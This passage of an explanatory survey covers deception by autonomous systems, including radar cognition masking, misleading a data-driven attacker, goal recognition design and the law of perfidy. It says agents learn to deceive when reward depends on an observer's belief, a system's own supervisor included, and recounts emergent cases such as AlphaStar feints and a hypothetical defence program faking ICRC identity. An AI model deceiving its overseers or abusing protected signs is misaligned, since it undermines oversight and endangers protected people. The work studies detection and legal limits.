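Pattanayak and colleagues tested their method with 50 random manoeuvres and two utility functions. The loss rose with the amount of masking. For the same amount, a radar hiding a utility based on squared precision needed changes about a tenth as large as one hiding a utility equal to the sum of the precisions.

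A longer study, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), also models errors in the adversary's measurements. The adversary then needs a statistical test, set to reject a genuine utility maximiser at most 5%, 10% or 20% of the time. The radar gives up some performance to choose responses that make the test more likely to reject its true utility. If the radar optimises only for masking, it gives the same response to every manoeuvre, as in the last row of the table.

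The adversary may instead know the radar's utility and want to find its resource limit, such as the total beam power it can use. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the radar departs from its limit by varying amounts so that the true limit barely fits the data.

In all this work, the adversary doesn't know that the radar may be masking. An adversary that knew this could pay more attention to utilities near the edge of the set, although it would still have many to choose from. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest treating that case as a game in which the adversary moves first, but they don't solve the game.

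### Teaching an attacker a weaker attack

An adversary may already know what it wants to do to a system but not how the system will respond. Fotiadis, Kanellopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Deception Against Data-Driven Linear-Quadratic Control*, consider an attacker who can push on a stable system and see its state $x$. The system follows $\dot x=Ax+B_a a$, where $a$ is the attack, and the attacker wants the rule $a=Kx$ that maximises

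$$\int_0^\infty (x^\top Qx-a^\top Ra)\,dt.$$

This is the usual LQ problem with the sign of the first term reversed. The attacker is rewarded for deviations and penalized for effort. It does not know the matrix $A$, so it has to collect data before it can find the best $K$.

The defender knows $A$. While the attacker is collecting data, the defender adds its own feedback $\Lambda x$ through the system's controls, whose effect is given by $B_u$. The attacker then learns the best attack on a system with matrix $A+B_u\Lambda$. This works whatever learning algorithm the attacker uses, because the data are accurate measurements of a real system, though not the one it will later attack. The defender can predict the result without any data by solving the Riccati equation

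$$(A+B_u\Lambda)^\top P+P(A+B_u\Lambda)+Q+PB_aR^{-1}B_a^\top P=0,$$

which gives the learned attack $K=R^{-1}B_a^\top P$.

In one example, deviations normally shrink at a rate of 1, and attacking takes so little effort that the best attack would make the system unstable. The defender wants the attacker to learn a gain of only 0.2. The equation gives $\Lambda=-4.1$, so deviations shrink at a rate of 5.1 while the attacker collects data. The attacker concludes that a strong attack isn't worth the effort. When it attacks the ordinary system with a gain of 0.2, deviations still shrink at a rate of 0.8.

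With many variables, the defender may not be able to produce the desired attack $\bar K$ exactly. It therefore minimises

$$\|K-\bar K\|^2+\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda^\top\Gamma\Lambda),$$

where the second term penalises large changes to the system's normal behaviour. The best $\Lambda$ satisfies the Riccati equation together with two others:

$$M\Pi+\Pi M^\top+B_aR^{-1}(K-\bar K)+(K-\bar K)^\top R^{-1}B_a^\top=0,$$

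$$\Lambda=-\Gamma^{-1}B_u^\top P\,\Pi.$$

The first equation is a Lyapunov equation, in which $M=A+B_u\Lambda+B_aK$ describes the system under both the deception and the learned attack. The matrix $\Pi$ measures how changes in the apparent dynamics would move the learned attack towards or away from $\bar K$. The three equations depend on one another, so Fotiadis and colleagues solve them in turn, starting with a guess for $\Lambda$. They find $P$ and then $\Pi$, move $\Lambda$ part of the way to its new value, and repeat. They prove that this procedure amounts to gradient descent and converges under certain conditions, although the solution it reaches may not be the best one.

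A simulation tested the method on a linear version of ADMIRE, a benchmark aircraft model. The attacker controls two of the aircraft's actuators, and the defender wants the attacker to learn to do nothing. After about 3,500 iterations, the method found a feedback that cut nine of the attack's ten coefficients to less than 28% of their original values and the tenth to 94%. Two published learning algorithms converged to the attack the defender had predicted.

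Weaker coefficients do not always mean much less damage. Fotiadis and colleagues measured damage as the total squared deviation of the aircraft's state:

| Attacker's effort penalty | Damage without deception | Damage with deception |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Unstable | 0.00795 |
| 0.4 | 0.02284 | 0.00792 |
| 0.6 | 0.00823 | 0.00791 |
| 0.8 | 0.00806 | 0.00791 |

At 0.6, the value used in the main test, deception reduced the damage by only 4%, because the original attack was too weak to do much. At 0.4 it reduced the damage by 65%, and at 0.2 it kept the aircraft stable. Deception therefore helps the defender most against strong attacks.

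The defender also has to guess what the attacker is trying to maximise. Even when the true $Q$ was five times the assumed $Q$ and the true $R$ was more than three times the assumed $R$, the same feedback cut every coefficient to about a quarter of its original size or less.

The attacker in this model does not suspect deception. Checking its data for inconsistencies wouldn't reveal the deception, but the attacker could keep measuring after the attack began and notice that the aircraft recovered more slowly than expected. The defender could respond by leaving the extra feedback on, but then the aircraft would keep behaving differently from how the defender normally wants it to.

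An attacker can use the same method against an operator who is learning from data how to stabilise a system. If the attacker knows the dynamics, it can add its own feedback so that the operator learns a poor controller. Fotiadis and colleagues find this version easier to solve, because a solution exists for any controller the attacker wants the operator to learn, as long as the operator can push the system in every direction the attacker can.

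## What does this imply for those who build, use and watch autonomous systems?

Designers built the controllers described so far to deceive, but a system can also learn to deceive without being told to. In Ornik and Topcu's framework, an agent has a reason to influence an observer's belief whenever the agent's reward depends on that belief and the agent can predict how its actions will change the belief. If wrong beliefs yield more reward than right ones, the best policy will be deceptive.

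The drone's designer may reward it only for reaching the hospital safely and saving charge. But an attacker who has guessed the destination will be waiting there, so the reward depends on the attacker's guess even though the designer never thought about what the attacker believes. In the earlier example, when the drone was at the last junction before the hospital and the attacker had guessed right, flying straight in had an expected payoff of −11, while swinging towards the harbour first had an expected payoff of 2. A program that learns by trial and error can discover the swing from the payoffs alone.

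The incentive to deceive disappears if neither the reward nor the agent's movement depends on what the observer believes. Suppose the reward is $R(s,a)$. At the last step, neither the best action nor its value depends on the belief $B$. The same then holds for each earlier step, so the agent gains nothing by changing the belief. If the drone's reward for arriving were 10 whatever the attacker guessed, its total would be 9 for flying straight in and 6 for swinging. The condition on movement matters because an observer who closes a road can hurt the agent without changing its reward function.

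Builders will often find this condition hard to meet. They can leave ambushes out of the drone's reward, but the drone will then fly into more of them. They can also forbid particular manoeuvres, but when a rule barred Ornik and Topcu's robber from one decoy, it used another and lost almost nothing. A system's own supervisor is also an observer, so the same incentive can arise if the reward depends on what the supervisor believes.

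The 2025 survey *AI Deception* relates these models to learned systems more broadly. It calls deception "programmed" when designers build it into the objective and "emergent" when it arises unintentionally in training. Adapting theories of why employees commit fraud, the survey says emergent deception needs an incentive left by training, the capability to deceive and a situation that triggers it, all at the same time. A belief-induced reward is one such incentive, and predicting an observer's belief is one such capability.

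Among learned systems, game-playing programs most closely match deceptive controllers. The survey lists poker programs that bluff and AlphaStar, which used feints to hide its real attacks in the strategy game StarCraft II. A bluff wins chips only by changing what opponents believe, so a program trained to win chips can learn to bluff without being told to. For other learned systems the connection is mostly an analogy, and the survey presents programmed deception as a "conceptual lens". A planner that misleads a simulated observer on a small grid is usually given the observer's formula and a short list of goals, so its success is not evidence about how often language models deceive people.

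### Changing the map so that goals show earlier

An observer who controls the environment can make some deception harder before any agent arrives. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, look for changes that make agents reveal their goals as early as possible. Their measure, *worst-case distinctiveness* (wcd), is the largest number of steps an agent can take while still being on a shortest route to at least two goals. With $\Pi^*(G)$ for the set of shortest routes to goal $G$,

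$$\text{wcd}=\max\big\{|\pi| : \pi \text{ begins a route in } \Pi^*(G') \text{ and one in } \Pi^*(G''),\; G'\neq G''\big\}.$$

A lower number is better for the observer. Suppose the drone can use seven corridors, each taking one minute: warehouse–A, A–B, B–hospital, B–harbour, warehouse–C, C–D and D–harbour.

| Destination | Shortest routes, all corridors open | Shortest route, B–harbour closed |
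|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Through A and B | Through A and B |
| Harbour | Through A and B, or through C and D | Through C and D |

Every route in the table takes 3 minutes. With all the corridors open, a harbour flight can share the first 2 minutes with a hospital flight, so the wcd is 2. Closing the corridor from B to the harbour sends harbour flights through C. They still take 3 minutes, but the drone's first move now reveals its destination, so the wcd is 0.

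Keren and colleagues give a similar example in an airport, where passengers bound for domestic or international gates can walk 4 steps before they have to turn. A single barrier cuts this to 0. Their method accepts only changes that leave every goal as close as it was. It picks the change that reduces the wcd most and, if several tie, the one that removes the fewest actions.

A planner calculates the wcd by planning two trips at once, one to each goal, with a tiny discount for every step the trips share. The discount is too small to justify a detour, so the planner returns the two shortest routes that stay together longest. On four sets of test problems, the better search method found an improvement in between 9% and 47% of cases. The average reduction was about 3.4 steps in three sets and 1 step in the fourth. Most problems therefore had no improvement without a drawback, or none that the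 program found within its 30-minute limit.

The measure assumes that agents take the shortest routes, but a deceiver may not. Still, closing the corridor means that deception requires a detour. A harbour flight could previously pass for a hospital flight for 2 minutes without lengthening its trip. Now it has to fly to A and back, which adds 2 minutes to the trip and lets it pass for a hospital flight for only 1 minute. In Rostobaya and colleagues' resource game, the closure would remove the benefit of deception altogether, because the best routes to the two depots would no longer share a stretch.

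*Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al.) extends the measure to agents that waste effort, deliberately or naively. If the attacker in the example allows for trips up to 2 minutes longer than necessary, a drone that flies to A and back could still be going to either depot, so the worst case is 2 minutes again. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* covers observers who miss some of the agent's moves, and adds sensors instead of barriers. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) covers agents that depart from optimal behaviour in other ways, such as giving future rewards a weight that changes over time.

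The same tools can also hide a goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) treats goal privacy as a design aim alongside goal transparency, so whoever controls the map can choose either. A drone operator with that control would keep the corridor from B to the harbour open to hide the drone's goal.

### Adjusting confidence to odd behaviour

An observer that can't change the map can at least be less sure of its conclusions when an agent behaves strangely. Masters and Sardina prove that Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 formula for inferring an agent's goal can instead assign a *higher* probability to the goal it already ranks as most likely. This happens when the agent wastes the same amount of effort whichever goal it has.

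Suppose the cost differences for two goals are 0 and 1, with $\beta=1$ and equal priors. The formula gives the first goal a probability of 65%. If the agent then flies in a circle that adds 4 to both differences, this probability rises to 73%, although the circle gives no evidence of where the agent is going. The probability rises because the same gap of 1 reduces the likelihood by a larger percentage when both differences are larger. An increase from 0 to 1 lowers a goal's likelihood by 46%, but an increase from 4 to 5 lowers it by 63%.

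Masters and Sardina replace the curve with a plain exponential and add a *rationality measure*,

$$\text{RM}=\max_g\frac{\text{cost}(s,g)}{\text{cost}(s,O,g)}.$$

The numerator is the cost of the lowest-cost route from the start $s$ to goal $g$, and the denominator is the cost of the lowest-cost route that includes everything the observer has seen. The measure is 1 if the agent's movement so far is efficient for at least one goal, and falls as the movement becomes wasteful for every goal. The observer then sets $\beta=\text{RM}^\gamma$, where a larger $\gamma$ makes its confidence drop faster as the measure falls, and gives each goal a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta\Delta_g}$.

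For example, both depots are 10 minutes from the warehouse, but the drone has circled so much that its trip will take at least 20 minutes to the hospital or 24 to the harbour. The rationality measure is 10/20 = 0.5, so $\beta=0.25$ when $\gamma=2$. The hospital's probability is then 73%, compared with 98% at $\beta=1$. In Masters and Sardina's own example, an agent heads efficiently for one of three goals and then starts looping. After ten loops, their observer's confidence in that goal has fallen from 98% to 34%, almost an even split among the three.

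They suggest that low confidence could serve as a warning of possible deception. This would catch an agent that wanders, but not one that goes straight to a false goal first. A drone bound for the hospital that first takes the shortest route to the harbour has a rationality measure of 1 all the way there, so the observer stays fully confident in the wrong depot. The measure drops only when the drone leaves the harbour, when the observer can already see that it is going somewhere else.

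A more recent approach learns how each agent normally behaves. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains a separate policy for each candidate goal on past trips to that goal, then chooses the goal whose policy best matches the new movement. One example is a person who always walks to the grocery shop through a park, although another route is just as short. If that person sets off along the other route, an observer who knows the habit can infer that they are probably going to work instead.

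In tests on a 9 × 9 grid and a simulated robot arm, this method beat earlier ones by more than 0.5 on an accuracy score from 0 to 1 when agents had consistent habits, and by about 0.1 to 0.3 when they were inefficient in other ways. The agents made errors but weren't trying to mislead anyone. If a drone always feints the same way, an observer using this method could learn that habit, provided the observer finds out afterwards where each flight went.

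### What deception does to bystanders

Pedestrians, other pilots and traffic controllers also judge where a vehicle is going from how it moves, and a feint meant for an attacker can mislead them too. Roboticists who want the opposite effect study *legible motion*, which lets people recognise a robot's goal quickly and confidently. A common score for a trip of length $T$ is

$$\text{legibility}=\frac{\int_0^T P(G^\star\mid\text{path up to }t)\,(T-t)\,dt}{\int_0^T (T-t)\,dt},$$

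where $G^\star$ is the true goal. The factor $T-t$ gives more weight to the early part of the trip. If observers of a 10-minute flight consider two depots equally likely for the first 5 minutes and are certain after that, the score is 0.63. If they become certain after 2 minutes, it is 0.82.

Bending a path away from the other possible goals can make the real goal clearer, so a legible path isn't necessarily the shortest. *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition* cites experiments in which people often recognised the goal of very inefficient movements quickly but took longer to recognise the goal of efficient ones.

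*From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* defines illegibility as 1 minus this score. Its planner looks for a path that is clear to friendly observers and misleading to hostile ones, given what each can see. This works well when the observers see different places. In one simulation, the planner's path stayed entirely out of the hostile observer's view and passed through the friendly observer's, raising the friendly observer's score from 0.44 on a straight path to 0.54.

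When both observers watched the same area, the planner had to compromise. In a test that gave the hostile observer four times the weight of the friendly one, the hostile observer's score fell from 0.43 to 0.37 and the friendly observer's fell from 0.44 to 0.37. With the weights reversed, the friendly observer's score still fell, from 0.43 to 0.39. An operator can avoid the conflict by sending the route to a trusted traffic controller over a secure channel, but that doesn't help a stranger on the ground who sees only the drone.

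### Has the work left simulation?

Published trials from 2025 and 2026 on robots or vehicles are hard to find, although armed forces and companies may not publish theirs. Dragan and colleagues had a robot arm deceive people in 2015, but only while reaching for bottles on a table. The recent planners have mostly run on simulated grids and maps.

Some of these simulations have become more demanding. Fang and colleagues tested their short-range planner with a decoy that moves slowly or fast during the trip while the true goal stays still. An ambiguous agent kept adjusting its path to stay midway between them, and an exaggerating one chased the decoy before turning back toward the true goal. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions* (2025) lets the observer place an obstacle in the agent's way. Its planner did better than planners designed for passive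 observers when the obstacle appeared at a critical stage of the trip, but it was tested on only two grid problems.

Deception would be harder with real vehicles. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, for instance, works in a two-dimensional space without obstacles and is given exactly what each observer can see. A drone operator would have to guess where the attacker's sensors are and how well they work.

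### Ruses and perfidy

Autonomous weapons are already in use, whether or not they plan deceptively. The International Committee of the Red Cross reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that armed forces use them against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally in places without civilians. It warns that the limits on where they are used and what they target are loosening.

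The law of armed conflict permits a great deal of deception. According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, *ruses of war* are lawful as long as they break no other rule of that law. Camouflage and decoys are standard examples, so a military drone may feint towards one target and attack another.

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by *perfidy*, which means gaining their confidence that the law requires protection and then betraying it. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) lists the treaty's examples, which include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian. States disagree about the scope of the ban. *Perfidy and ruses of war*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, notes that the US manual covers killing and wounding, while the ICRC's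 study of customary law adds capture.

The mathematics of deception is the same for ruses and perfidy. A controller can gain as much belief-induced reward by making the enemy think a drone is an air ambulance as by making the enemy think it is heading for the harbour. The builder has to impose the distinction, for instance by removing protected signals from the actions the controller can choose.

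Scholars disagree about whether deceiving a machine can be perfidy. Suppose an autonomous weapon holds its fire because it detects a white flag, and the soldiers who raised the flag then attack. Velenczei argued in 2025 that perfidy requires a victim capable of belief and trust. Machines lack both, so deceiving one might not count as perfidy.

Less than a year later, Velenczei, Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik argued for a broader reading in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), an article on the Lieber Institute's law blog. The article describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts medical identification codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as protected and withholds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones. The three argue that the software relied on the signal in the relevant sense, because it held back an attack in order to follow the law.

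Their main argument is that if deceiving a machine in this way were lawful, the armed forces whose systems respected protective signals most reliably would be the easiest to exploit. Those forces would then have reason to make their systems ignore such signals. This is a strong argument about the purpose of the rule, but it doesn't settle what the treaty's words "confidence" and "believe" require.

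White and colleagues limit the broader reading to cases where the people who design or direct a system intend to exploit legal protection. They leave open what should happen if a system learns to do this on its own. Kwik and Adriaan Wiese examine that possibility in the Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025), where IHL stands for international humanitarian law.

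Kwik and Wiese imagine a program that defends a military network and learns by trial and error to minimise successful attacks. It may find that attackers tend to leave the systems of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) alone. If it can already create decoys, it could disguise the network as belonging to the ICRC. Nobody has told it to deceive, but its reward depends on what attackers believe. Kwik and Wiese present this scenario as plausible but do not report an actual case.

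Perfidy requires intent, so the operator's ignorance might rule it out. It also requires a kind of harm that a purely defensive disguise may not cause. But Kwik and Wiese argue that ignorance would not excuse misuse of the emblem. Article 38 of the same treaty forbids improper use of the red cross and similar signs, whether or not anyone intended it or was deceived by it. An operator could therefore break the law through a disguise that the program generated.

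They suggest using additional supervised training to stop such programs from imitating protected names, signs and network addresses, although combining this with trial-and-error learning is technically difficult. The ICRC is also developing a digital emblem backed by certificates, which would be much harder to fake than a logo on a website. A program without the additional training would still do better by convincingly faking the emblem whenever attackers respected it but didn't check the certificate.
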